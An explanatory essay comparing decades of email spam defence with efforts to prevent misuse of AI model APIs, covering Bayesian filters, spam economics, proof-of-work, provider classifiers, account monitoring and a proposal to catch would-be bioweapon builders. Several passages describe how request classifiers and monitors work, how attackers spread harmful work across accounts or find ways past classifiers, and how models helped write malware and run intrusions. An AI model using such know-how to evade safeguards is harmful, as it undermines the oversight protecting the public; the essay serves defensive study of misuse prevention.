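# What email spam control teaches about preventing abuse of AI model APIs

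## How spam was contained and how model APIs are abused

Email spam is unwanted mail sent in bulk, usually to sell something or defraud the reader. It became a serious nuisance in the 1990s, and over the next two decades mail services brought it under control without stopping spammers from sending it. Companies that run large AI models now have a similar problem. They sell access through a model API, an interface that lets customers send requests to a model on the company's computers and pay for what they use. Some customers use it to write scams, break into computer networks, or copy the model from its answers, and some resell access without permission. Mail operators have about thirty years of experience with strangers who abuse a cheap automated service, but how much of that experience is useful to a model provider depends on details of both systems.

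### How an email travels

When someone sends an email, their mail server first has to find a server that accepts mail for the recipient's domain, such as example.org. It looks up the domain in the Domain Name System, the internet's public directory, and gets back one or more records, each with the name of a receiving server and a preference number. It tries the server with the lowest number first, then the next if the connection fails. The two servers then exchange short text commands in the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from the early 1980s. The sending server gives a return address, lists the recipients and transmits the message. Once the receiving server has replied "250 OK", it is responsible for the message and must deliver it, pass it on or report the failure to the return address. The recipient's mail service then runs its filters and puts the message in the inbox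 or the spam folder.

This exchange does not establish who the sender is. The return address is whatever the sending machine supplies, and the "From" line that the reader sees is separate text that need not match it. In *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, a draft revision of the standard, Klensin (2024) calls such mail "inherently insecure" because even fairly casual users can connect directly to a receiving server and forge a message that fools a naive recipient. But he thinks making the address fields harder to set would be largely misguided, since legitimate senders need the same freedom, for example when an assistant writes on behalf of a manager or a mailing list directs error reports to a special address. Many early servers were also open relays, which forwarded mail for any stranger and so hid where it came from.

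The protocol's designers cared most about not losing mail. The traditional rule was to deliver whatever could be delivered, regardless of content, and return the rest to its sender. Klensin concedes that this may no longer be practical when junk "vastly exceeds" wanted mail, but he would still let a server silently discard a message only with very high confidence that it is seriously fraudulent, dangerous or otherwise inappropriate. Wrongly treating a legitimate message as spam, known as a false positive, damages trust in the whole system.

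Once a spammer had paid for a computer, a connection and a list of addresses, sending another million messages also cost almost nothing, while the recipients' mail services paid to process and store them. Address lists were easy to get. The Boston Globe's *The facts of spam* (1998) described a company that used a program to collect addresses from internet discussion groups and offered more than 35 million of them to paying customers on its website. One of the owners promised to set up a new customer in 15 minutes.

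### Spam from the 1990s to now

The first known case dates from 1978, when Digital Equipment Corporation advertised a new computer to some 400 users of the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner. Such advertising remained rare until 1994, when a law firm advertised its immigration services in more than 6,000 discussion groups at once and made the word "spam" popular. A few years later, Lorrie Faith Cranor of AT&T and Brian LaMacchia of Microsoft analysed the logs of more than 1.7 million messages that had arrived at AT&T and Lucent. They found that spam was rising from an initial 5 percent of internet mail, the Globe reported.

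Mail operators and their allies used several defences against spam. Content filters score a message by its words, links and other features and divert likely spam. Sender authentication lets a receiving server check that a message comes from the domain it names. Reputation systems use the past behaviour of an address or domain to decide how to treat its next message. Limits and charges on volume aim to make sending in bulk harder or more expensive. Shared blocklists let many receivers refuse mail from the same known sources. Pressure on banks and hosting companies targets the business behind the spam. This approach gained force after researchers bought goods from spammers' shops and traced the payments.

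All of these defences were added to the old protocol, SMTP, which is still in use. The US standards agency NIST recommends that organisations add protections against forgery to it. Mail servers can read the messages they handle, which privacy advocates dislike but which has helped spam filters a good deal. Portland State University's course page *Email Security* explains that encryption between servers protects a message only while it travels between them, and that every server along the way decrypts the text before passing the message on.

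Spam's share of email has stayed high, but people now see less of it. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025*, an annual survey by the Russian security company, puts spam at 44.99% of all mail for that year, down 2.28 percentage points from 2024, with a peak of 52.87% in November. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages every minute and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and malware. If both figures hold, Gmail blocks about 14 billion messages a day and lets through up to 14 million bad ones. Google's percentage deserves some caution, since a mail service can only estimate the spam it misses.

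Other large services report numbers of the same order. Microsoft (2025) screened 5 billion emails a day for malware and phishing. It flagged 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flagged 8.3B Phishing Emails in Q1 as QR Codes, CAPTCHAs Rise* (2026), and about 7.6 billion in the second, according to KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* (2026). Spam has therefore been contained but not eliminated, and spammers still look for whatever the filters let through. Kaspersky found that in 2025 this included emails from the sign-up process of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A new OpenAI API customer creates an "organization" and can invite members by email. Spammers typed their links and phone numbers into the organization's name field and entered their victims as members, and OpenAI's platform sent out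 the invitations.

### How a model API works

An ordinary customer first opens an account with a provider, which typically requires an email address and a means of payment. The customer then generates an API key, a long secret string that works as a password for software. Each request contains the key and some text, such as a question or a document to summarise. The provider's computers check the key, run the model on the text, send back the result and add the cost to the account's bill. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. Customers pay for the tokens they send and, usually at a higher rate, for the tokens the model produces. On the cheaper models, a request of a few hundred words costs a small fraction of a cent.

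A model API provider starts from a better position than a mail server operator did in 1995, because every request belongs to an account and has a price, and the same company handles both the request and the response.

That position is weaker when somebody else stands between the provider and the person making the request. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to several developers' models on their cloud platforms, and the customer's account is with the platform. Resellers pass their customers' requests to a provider through their own accounts, with or without permission. Even a legitimate application adds a layer. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) points out that the "user" of an API may be a developer or somebody using the developer's product. A key also works for anyone who holds it. Microsoft's yearly digital defence report (2026) lists the theft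 of AI serving capacity among current attacks.

### What OpenAI found in its first two years

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its API in June 2020, starting with a small group. According to the company's 2022 account, the misuse that followed was very different from what it had expected. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with its programming model Codex, for malware. Because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles, it capped the length of the model's output. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to think that short posts boosting misleading content could be the greater risk.

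Meanwhile, OpenAI detected and stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse its GPT-3 model for a much wider range of purposes. Its examples include role-play of racist fantasies and spam promotions for dubious medical products, which are also common in email spam. OpenAI reviewed each proposed use and set token quotas and rate limits, which cap how much a customer can request in a given time. The rate limits, meant in part to curb spam, also helped honest customers control their spending. OpenAI admits that it acted more slowly when it had no clear policy on a type of misuse. It ended the waiting list for the API once it was more confident that it could detect abuse.

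"Hundreds" includes only the people the company caught, and the company itself asked what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect. The models of that period could also do far less than today's, so the list is a poor guide to the worst that a customer might attempt now. But it is decent evidence that ordinary commercial abuse starts soon after a provider opens an API to the public, when the provider may well have been focused on other problems.

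### High-volume and low-volume misuse

Using a model API to write medical spam and using it to help build a biological weapon are both misuse, but a defence that works against one may do nothing to stop the other. It is useful to distinguish such cases by how much harm a single request can do.

High-volume misuse does little harm per request, and the abuser needs a great many requests to succeed. It includes scams, fake comments, the resale of access, and illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs against the provider's terms. Phishing is the clearest example. Roman Dedenok, an anti-spam expert at Kaspersky, says in SunStar's *Kaspersky reports 15% growth in malicious email attacks in 2025* that generative AI lets attackers produce convincing, personalised messages at scale with minimal effort, adapting the tone and language to each target.

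Low-volume misuse can do great harm. The standard examples are a serious intrusion into a computer network and help with a biological weapon. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, a survey of safeguards written for the research organisation GovAI, Clifford warned that even a single case could be catastrophic if models were powerful enough. GPT-4 was a leading model at the time, and Clifford thought its factual mistakes limited its value for cyberattacks. That is less reassuring now, as Microsoft describes AI as lowering the cost of sophisticated capabilities and letting attackers work faster and more autonomously.

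Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts. A scammer who needs a million messages gets only a thousand, which probably isn't worth the trouble. But if a thousand people try over the years to get decisive help with a pathogen, one will succeed on average, even if each tries only once. A determined person will rephrase the question and try again, which raises the odds of success.

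Traffic volume does not distinguish the two kinds. An AI agent breaking into a network may send thousands of requests in an afternoon, but so may an agent fixing bugs for a software company, and the intruder needs to succeed only once. Some cases fall in between, such as a fraudster who spends a week targeting one company's finance department.

### Four conditions behind the spam defences

Spam defences relied on four conditions: receivers observed each abuser many times, spammers' identities cost something to replace, profit margins were thin, and an intermediary between the spammer and the victim was able and willing to act. Each defence depends on some of these conditions more than others, so each has to be tested separately by asking which conditions it depends on and whether they hold for the kind of AI misuse in question.

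When a bulk mail campaign sends one pitch to millions of people, a large mail service sees many copies, and some recipients report it. A model provider can see more because it handles every request an account makes. Clifford describes how providers can use this information to flag a customer as high-risk when their requests repeatedly trip a filter, and then warn them, reduce their access or ban them. The method depends on repeated suspicious requests from the same customer. Someone who puts four dangerous questions among a hundred ordinary ones gives the provider very little evidence, and a high-volume abuser can spread the work over many accounts so that each account shows less of it.

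A ban hurts an abuser only if starting again costs something, and it has never cost spammers much. Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain 2025* (2025), a study by a consulting group, counted nearly 20 million domains in malware, phishing and spam attacks and found that bulk registration of domains for criminal purposes had risen by 177%. Cheap identities were tolerable in email because each spam message earned so little that even a small replacement cost mattered. API accounts may cost more to set up, particularly where the provider asks for a phone number or a valid card, but account farms, businesses that create fake accounts in bulk, lower that cost. The price hardly matters for low-volume misuse, since the abuser may need only one account.

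Raising spammers' costs could put them out of business without anyone having to catch them, because their profit margins were thin. Very few recipients buy anything, so each sale has to pay for an enormous number of messages. One sales operation that relied on such advertising kept about 16% of its revenue as profit, and a moderate rise in costs would have wiped that out. Margins are probably similarly thin in much AI-assisted fraud and in the resale of cheap access. But a gang that hopes to extort millions from one hospital can absorb a tenfold increase in its costs, and a person who wants to kill people isn't trying to make a profit.

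Every email has to pass through the recipient's mail service, which earns nothing from the spammer and whose own users suffer from the spam. A model provider is just as well placed to intervene, but its incentives are more mixed. It earns revenue from a scammer's tokens as it does from anyone else's, and the victims are mostly not its customers. Distillation and stolen payment cards hurt the provider directly, so it will probably pursue those harder. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, no provider handles the request, and as Clifford notes, a user can often switch off the filters by changing a few lines of code.

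## Filtering messages and filtering requests

A mail service can refuse some messages because of where they come from, but it has to judge the rest by their content. Early filters did this with handwritten rules, such as treating any message that began "Dear Friend" as spam. The programmer Paul Graham wrote in *A Plan for Spam* (2002) that he had spent about six months on such rules. Looking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of his other mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and he lost more legitimate mail each time he tightened the rules. He then tried counting words, which worked much better.

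### A filter built from word counts

Graham started with two sets of his own email, about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. His program counted how often each word appeared in each set, including words in the headers (the routing information at the top of a message) and in the hidden formatting code. It then calculated the probability that a message containing a given word was spam.

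If a word appears 400 times in 4,000 spam messages and 20 times in 4,000 legitimate ones, its rates are 0.1 and 0.005 per message. Its spam probability is the first rate divided by the sum of the two, or about 95%. Graham counted every appearance in legitimate mail twice to make false positives rarer, which lowers the figure to about 91%. He ignored very rare words and kept all probabilities between 1% and 99%, so that no single word was treated as proof.

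When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 50% and combines them using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A word with spam probability p multiplies the odds that the message is spam by p/(1 − p):

odds after reading = odds before reading × p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) × … × p₁₅/(1 − p₁₅)

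Graham's filter started each message at 1 to 1 odds of being spam. One borderline message contained "madam", which had a 99% spam probability and multiplied the odds by 99, and "shortest", which had a spam probability of just under 5% and divided them by about 20. All fifteen words gave combined odds of about 9.3 to 1, or a probability of 0.9027, barely above his threshold of 0.9. Few messages came this close, so he thought the exact threshold hardly mattered.

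The formula treats each word as independent evidence. Words that tend to appear together, as "madam" and "republic" do in some scam letters, therefore count for more than they should, which makes the probabilities too extreme. This does little harm when the filter only has to separate spam from other mail.

Graham also wanted every mail program to have a second delete button, for spam. Each click would add a message to one of the piles and update the word counts. If spammers started writing "V1agra", a few users would delete the messages as spam, and the misspelling would become evidence of spam. In Graham's own filter, "Viagra" eventually had a spam probability of 98.48% and "V1agra" 99.98%. The ordinary spelling therefore multiplied the odds that a message was spam by about 65, and the disguised one by about 5,000.

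Two research groups had published filters of this type in 1998, but the better one caught only 92% of spam and wrongly flagged 1.16% of legitimate mail. In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), Graham attributed its weaker results mainly to ignoring the headers, and partly to a training set with only 160 spam messages. His own improved filter missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages in a month. It wrongly flagged five of about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%, though he didn't trust a figure based on so few cases. His results also came from one programmer's inbox. A message that mentioned the programming language Lisp was almost certain to reach him, and most people's mail is less distinctive.

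### How spammers adapted

Within a year, spammers were writing messages specifically to get past such filters. They added random dictionary words or passages from books, broke words up with spaces, and sent pictures instead of text. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reported that these tricks mostly failed. Random words were as likely to be spammy as innocent, and broken words were rare in legitimate mail, so the fragments helped filters identify spam. The only strategy Graham expected to work was rewriting the pitch in neutral language, which he thought spammers' software could not do because "it would take AI to do that." AI can do it now, which is mainly a problem for recipients' filters.

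The spam that got past Graham's filter was mostly a line or two of neutral text with a link. Graham found this encouraging because response rates were 15 per million at best, and a spammer who has to hide the sales pitch behind an extra click loses some of those few customers. A filter can therefore reduce a spammer's sales even from the messages it lets through.

He was less successful at predicting who would run the filters. He favoured a separate filter for each user, because a spammer could not test a message against millions of different word lists, and he was pessimistic about filters shared by a whole network. The large mail services built shared filters anyway, which they could do because so many of their users reported spam. When one recipient reports a message, the service can protect everyone who has yet to receive it. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, calls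 this feedback "key" to Gmail's filtering, alongside signals about the sending address and domain.

Word counts are now a small part of the method. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how Gmail combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier (which adds up weighted evidence, much as Graham's filter does) and a deep-learning classifier, so that a spammer had to get past all three. Google then replaced the component that turns text into numbers with one that better handles look-alike letters and invisible characters. Spam detection improved by 38% and the false positive rate fell by 19.4% (Google, 2023). A year later, the company added a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) reports that this model alone increased the amount of spam blocked by 20% and that it processes a thousand times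 as many user reports a day. Google gives only relative changes, so it is hard to tell how much spam these upgrades removed from inboxes.

Spammers also file false reports. Between late November 2017 and early 2018, Bursztein's team saw at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He recommends capping how much any one user can contribute to the training data, comparing each new filter with the old one, and testing it on a fixed set of known cases before release.

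### Screening requests to a model

Model providers use the same kind of tool. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers alongside its main model. These smaller AI systems check the customer's requests and the model's answers, and they can stop a response. Checking the answers is useful because a vague request can still produce something dangerous.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. A flagged request went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. The company said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

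A spam filter gets its training examples from recipients, but a model provider has nobody in that position. The customer who sends an abusive request will not report it, and the victim of a scam letter rarely knows which model wrote it, if any. Anthropic therefore has to write its own definition of abuse. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how its staff drew up rules on what to allow, asked experts for comments, made training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic can also learn from its own investigations and from outside researchers who test the safeguards. Gmail's users report both missed spam and wrongly filtered messages, but a provider's ordinary customers complain only when the classifier blocks something harmless, so the provider hears far more about false positives than about the abuse it missed.

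The wording of a request is also weaker evidence than the wording of an email. Graham's approach relied on spammers having to deliver their message, which is a sales pitch. Someone asking a model for help doesn't have to say what it is for. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to prevent. A request to find flaws in software may likewise come from its owner or from an intruder. Ideally, people with different purposes would get different answers to the same request, but a filter that reads only the request can't tell them apart.

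According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic dealt with this by deliberately setting the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, which the company calls its "safety margin". In the week of the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. By August the retrained biology classifier had cut such switches by about 85%, although questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

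Anthropic at first made the cybersecurity classifier stricter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around it within days of Fable 5's launch, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but produces more false positives during routine programming. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced false positives below their level at Fable 5's launch, but it kept a wide safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was more capable.

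### Why rare abuse makes flags unreliable

Suppose a filter catches 99% of abuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Those would be good figures for filtering either email or API requests. But the chance that a flag is correct also depends on how common abuse is. Kaspersky estimated that about 45% of email in 2025 was spam. For a model API, assume for illustration that 1 request in 10,000 is abusive.

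| Out of 1 million | Email | Model requests |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 450,000 | 100 |
| Abusive and flagged | 445,500 | 99 |
| Harmless but flagged | 550 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 99.9% | about 9% |

A flag multiplies the odds of abuse by 990, which is 99% divided by 0.1%. For email, the odds that a message is spam rise from nearly 1 to 1 to about 810 to 1. For requests, the odds of abuse start at 1 to 9,999, so even a flagged request is about ten times as likely to be harmless as abusive. Graham left the starting odds out of his formula because the share of spam in his mail varied so much, even within a day, that he thought it useless for prediction. He noted that including the starting odds would probably improve a filter where spam was consistently very rare or very common.

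The true rate of abusive requests to a model API varies with the model and the type of abuse, and 1 in 10,000 may be far too high for biological weapons. At 1 in 10,000, a provider would have to cut its false positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10 million for its flags to be as likely to be correct as the email filter's. No classifier is likely to achieve that when the wording of requests is ambiguous.

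When most flags are false, a provider is limited in what it can reasonably do on the strength of one. A mail service can put a flagged message in the spam folder, where the recipient can still find it. Sending a request to a weaker model is similarly mild, so Anthropic can reasonably do it even if most flags are wrong. If the classifiers acted in 4% of sessions and 1 session in 10,000 were abusive, at most 1 in 400 of those interventions would be justified, so banning customers after a single flag would be unreasonable.

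Bursztein advises services to limit how often an attacker can test a filter and how much they learn from each attempt. Anthropic does a version of this. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, it charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has answered. As of September 2026, it did this only for biology, distillation and frontier language model development, the categories with the fewest false positives.

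### What an account's history adds

A second flag on the same account adds less evidence than the first because the two are not independent. A virologist who triggers the biology classifier in the morning will probably trigger it again in the afternoon for the same innocent reason. If the flags were independent and 1 account in 10,000 were abusive, the odds of abuse would rise from about 1 to 10 after the first flag to about 98 to 1 after the second, but the correlation makes the actual increase smaller. A reviewer therefore needs different evidence from the account's history, such as what the customer did with the earlier answers or whether the requests add up to a project that makes sense.

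Harmful work can also be spread over many requests that look innocent one by one, so a provider that judges each request separately will miss some of it, however good its classifier is. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic gives this as the reason it keeps all prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic's staff can't read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and a log they can't alter records each access.

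Many business customers disliked the policy because they had bought access on the condition that the provider kept nothing. Banks and hospitals also have legal duties about who may see their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise the company announced in September 2026. The records can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across sessions and accounts, any warning goes to the customer's own security team, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

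OpenAI has a similar plan. Its existing safeguards for customers with zero data retention examine each interaction separately, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may be visible only across several interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the planned system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying text. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a specific customer, with written notice, if it needs to investigate a severe risk.

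Sending warnings to the customer makes sense when the threat is a stolen API key or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to know. It is useless when the customer is the abuser. Relying on these warnings may be tolerable when the customer is a large bank, but it would be unwise when the customer is an unknown company that opened its account last week.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three Anthropic employees (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), provides some of the best public evidence on what account histories reveal. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators found them. It leaves out other banned accounts because Anthropic knew too little about what they had done.

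The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attack techniques, which gave 13,873 observations. They then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat posed by the person, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. They added these components instead of multiplying them, as a more traditional formula would, because multiplying would give a score of zero to somebody who had built working malware but not yet used it.

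The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found that requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6%, while requests for help finding user accounts inside a network, which implies that the attacker has already got in, rose by 8.9%. Preparation was still much more common. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to write malware, and only 54 used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

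Security teams have traditionally judged attackers by their technical skill and by the number of techniques they use. Neither was much help in the study described in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Skill was part of the study's score, so the researchers removed it before comparing skill with the rest of the score. The correlation was only 0.28, which means skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest, probably because the model now does much of the skilled work. The least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

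The highest score, 100, went to a state-sponsored spying operation that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, no more than some accounts that scored as low risk. It differed from those accounts in its scaffolding, software the attackers had built around the model so that it could carry out one stage of the attack after another with little human involvement. Guru and colleagues expect such scaffolding to be a more lasting sign of danger than any list of techniques. A filter that checks single requests is poorly suited to detecting it.

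The study's results call for some caution because all 832 people in it were caught. If skilled attackers are better at avoiding detection, the sample contains too few of them, and those in it may not be typical. Anthropic also devised the score itself. Still, the study makes it hard to defend a monitoring system that ignores customers who seem like amateurs.

### Catching the person instead of the request

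The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that a provider can prevent catastrophic misuse even if users can still trick its models into answering. He was mainly considering a small group of non-experts trying to make biological weapons. They would need something like many hours of expert advice, which he estimated at hundreds or perhaps thousands of requests. The provider has to catch only one of those requests, provided that it then bans the user and calls the police.

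In Greenblatt's plan, the provider removes the relevant biology from the training data of its main model. Customers who need biology use a separate version with identity checks and much closer monitoring. Several AI monitors check each request, and people review the most suspicious 0.1%. Suppose the monitors flag a harmful request only 5% of the time. A user who sends 100 such requests has a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of getting them all through, so the provider catches about 99.4% of these users before they finish.

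Human review is essential. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would see about 200 harmless requests for every harmful one, so bans could not be automatic. Even with review, some bans would be mistaken, and customers would need a way to appeal. The calculation also assumes that each request is a separate chance to catch the user, but someone with a reliable way to fool the monitors could send a hundred requests as safely as one. Greenblatt replies that finding such a method takes many attempts, each of which risks a ban. He would have teams of biologists and AI experts try to get about 50 varied requests past the monitors before anyone relied on the system.

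With 200 serious attempts, though, about one would still succeed on average. Greenblatt suggests that if more than three police investigations into attempted bioweapons were open at once, the provider would shut down the biology service or monitor it much more strictly. That seems sensible, but it relies on the company closing a profitable product at short notice. Competition is a similar problem, because a biology student who keeps getting suspended will be tempted to move to a provider with looser rules.

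The most serious objection is that a dangerous user may not need a hundred requests. If ten good answers were enough, the same monitors would catch only 40% of such users. Greenblatt was writing when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were among the leading models, and he doubted that so few answers could be decisive. Anthropic now says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The number of requests needed has probably fallen since then and will probably fall further. A provider could compensate by improving its monitors or, for a narrow scientific tool with few users, by having a person check every request.

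Greenblatt treated cybercrime separately. Thousands of people already hack for a living, and he thought the main effect of AI would be to make their work cheaper. On that view, it is acceptable for some harmful requests to get through. He suggested that keeping them below 100,000 might be enough to keep the damage under $100 million, an average of $1,000 per request. That estimate may be reasonable for ordinary fraud, but it is less convincing for an autonomous agent inside a hospital's network, where a few hundred requests could do far more damage than the average implies.

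He also doubted that a provider could check the identity of everyone who uses its main model, and without those checks a banned hacker can come back. The biology plan has the same weakness if its identity checks are poor, because the 99.4% figure holds only if the provider can tell that all 100 requests come from the same person.

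## Volume, cost and the price of each message

A spam filter has to classify each message as good or bad. This would be unnecessary if sending spam lost money, so engineers and economists spent years looking for a way to charge for email. Model providers already charge for every request, but whether the price deters abuse depends on how much the abuser earns per request.

A spammer's profit can be written as

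profit = N(pv − c) − F

where N is the number of messages sent, p is the conversion rate (the share of messages that lead to a sale), v is what the spammer earns per sale, c is the cost of sending one message, and F is the fixed costs, such as software and web hosting. If pv is larger than c, each extra message adds to the profit, so the spammer should send as many as possible. If c is larger, every message loses money. Filters lower p, charges raise c, and limits on volume lower N, which may leave the spammer unable to cover F.

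### What Storm's emails earned

Until 2008 outsiders could only guess at p. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured it by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam. Storm's machines fetched their address lists and message templates through proxies, which were other hijacked machines. The researchers deliberately infected eight of their own virtual computers, which Storm then used as proxies. Their software replaced links to the spammers' websites with links to harmless copies in the instructions passing through. The researchers sent no spam themselves, and recipients got no more of it than they would have otherwise.

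The copy of Storm's online pharmacy let visitors fill a shopping cart but showed an error page when they clicked "Checkout". The researchers counted each of these clicks as a sale. This may overstate sales a little, since some buyers might have changed their minds or had an invalid card.

Over 26 days, Storm assigned 347,590,389 pharmacy emails to machines that used these proxies. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them. The emails led to 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases worth $2,731.88 in total. That is one attempted purchase per 12.4 million emails assigned, or $7.86 per million.

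The spammer's share was probably smaller, because online pharmacies typically paid 40–50% of a sale to whoever brought in the customer. At 50%, the spammer would have earned $3.93 per million emails, so a charge of one cent per 2,500 emails would have eliminated the profit. Someone sending 60 emails a day would have paid about nine cents a year.

Spammers for hire charged just under $80 per million emails, about 20 times what the pharmacy campaign could have afforded. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's controllers ran the campaign themselves, with few costs beyond paying two or three good programmers. The eight proxies handled roughly 1.5% of Storm's machines, which suggests that the whole campaign brought in about $7,000 a day.

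With only 28 sales, chance alone could put the true revenue anywhere from about $5 to $11 per million emails. Storm's fake postcards, which tricked people into installing a program, succeeded once per 265,000 emails, nearly 50 times as often as the pharmacy emails. The researchers warned strongly against applying their rates elsewhere, so $7.86 is best treated as an example of how little bulk spam can earn.

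Spam does far more damage than these earnings suggest. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their merchants took in about $200 million worldwide. That is roughly $100 of damage per dollar of revenue, even though the damage figure covers only one country. At that ratio, even a clumsy defence can be worthwhile. A charge on email that cost honest users $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut the damage by just over 5%.

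### Proposals to charge for email

Few people wanted to pay for email. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that the sender's computer should instead have to solve a puzzle for each message. The computing time would hardly bother someone who wrote a few emails a day but would slow down someone who sent millions.

The best-known version is Hashcash, invented by Adam Back. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The sender's computer hashes the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number together, changing the number until the hash begins with enough zeros. If the target is 20 zero bits, each try has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of success, so the search takes about a million tries on average. The recipient can check the answer with one calculation. Including the address and the time stops a spammer from using the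 same answer for a million recipients.

Computers differ greatly in speed, so a puzzle that took a fast PC ten seconds might have taken a handheld computer an hour. Researchers later designed puzzles that depend on memory access, which reduced the gap between the slowest and fastest machines to about a factor of four.

Another proposal was a refundable deposit, which the sender would lose if the recipient rejected the message as spam. Suppose the deposit was one cent and only 1 in 1,000 recipients claimed it. A million spam messages would then cost $10, more than Storm's pharmacy emails earned per million sent, while honest senders would get nearly all their money back. But somebody would have to hold the deposits and settle disputes.

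### The dispute over puzzles

In 2004 Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They first considered a spammer who buys computers. Each machine costs about $1 a day, including power and an internet connection, and the spammer wants to earn another $1 a day from it. Spammers had once charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents per email, and at that price a machine would need to send 2,000 emails a day. Each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to keep the machine below that number.

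They then assumed that spammers had hijacked a million computers. Reducing spam to 1% of legitimate mail would mean limiting each computer to 250 emails a day, which requires a puzzle that takes 346 seconds, or nearly six minutes, for each email.

The average computer sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists, but some people sent far more. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The harder puzzle would have stopped 1.56% of them from sending all their mail, even if their computers worked on puzzles all day. Because many people switch on a computer shortly before they use it, Laurie and Clayton also looked at the records on an hourly basis, and the figure rose to 13%. For the easier puzzle, after allowing for spammers who buy faster machines, the figures were 0.62% and 5%. They concluded that a puzzle on every email was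 not viable.

Half of this argument looks weaker after the Storm study. Storm's pharmacy emails brought in $7.86 per million, while a price of 0.1 cents per email is $1,000 per million, well over 100 times as much. At Storm's rate, a spammer whose computer costs $1 a day would have to send about 127,000 emails a day to break even, and a puzzle that takes 0.7 seconds per email would prevent the computer from sending that many. But the point about hijacked computers still holds, because somebody else pays for the machine and the electricity. With a puzzle that takes 43 seconds, a million stolen machines could still send 2 billion emails a day, worth about $16,000 at Storm's rate, so the puzzle would reduce the spammers' income without making them lose money.

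Back objected that people could be required to do proof-of-work only for their first message to a new contact. In *Proof-of-work analysis*, a reply on a cryptography mailing list, Laurie (2004) accepted that this might change the calculation but said it would add "lots of complications".

Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, proposed basing the puzzle's difficulty on the sender's record. A new address would start with puzzles that took nearly six minutes. They would get easier as it sent legitimate mail and harder again if it sent spam. In their example, which assumed that filters never made mistakes, a sender caught once in a week spent an average of 317 seconds per email, while an ordinary sender spent about 13 seconds on each of the first 525 emails. Liu, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, later simulated a simpler version in which filters caught 99% of spam and wrongly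 flagged 1% of legitimate mail. Spammers in that simulation spent 349 seconds per email, and honest senders spent 52.

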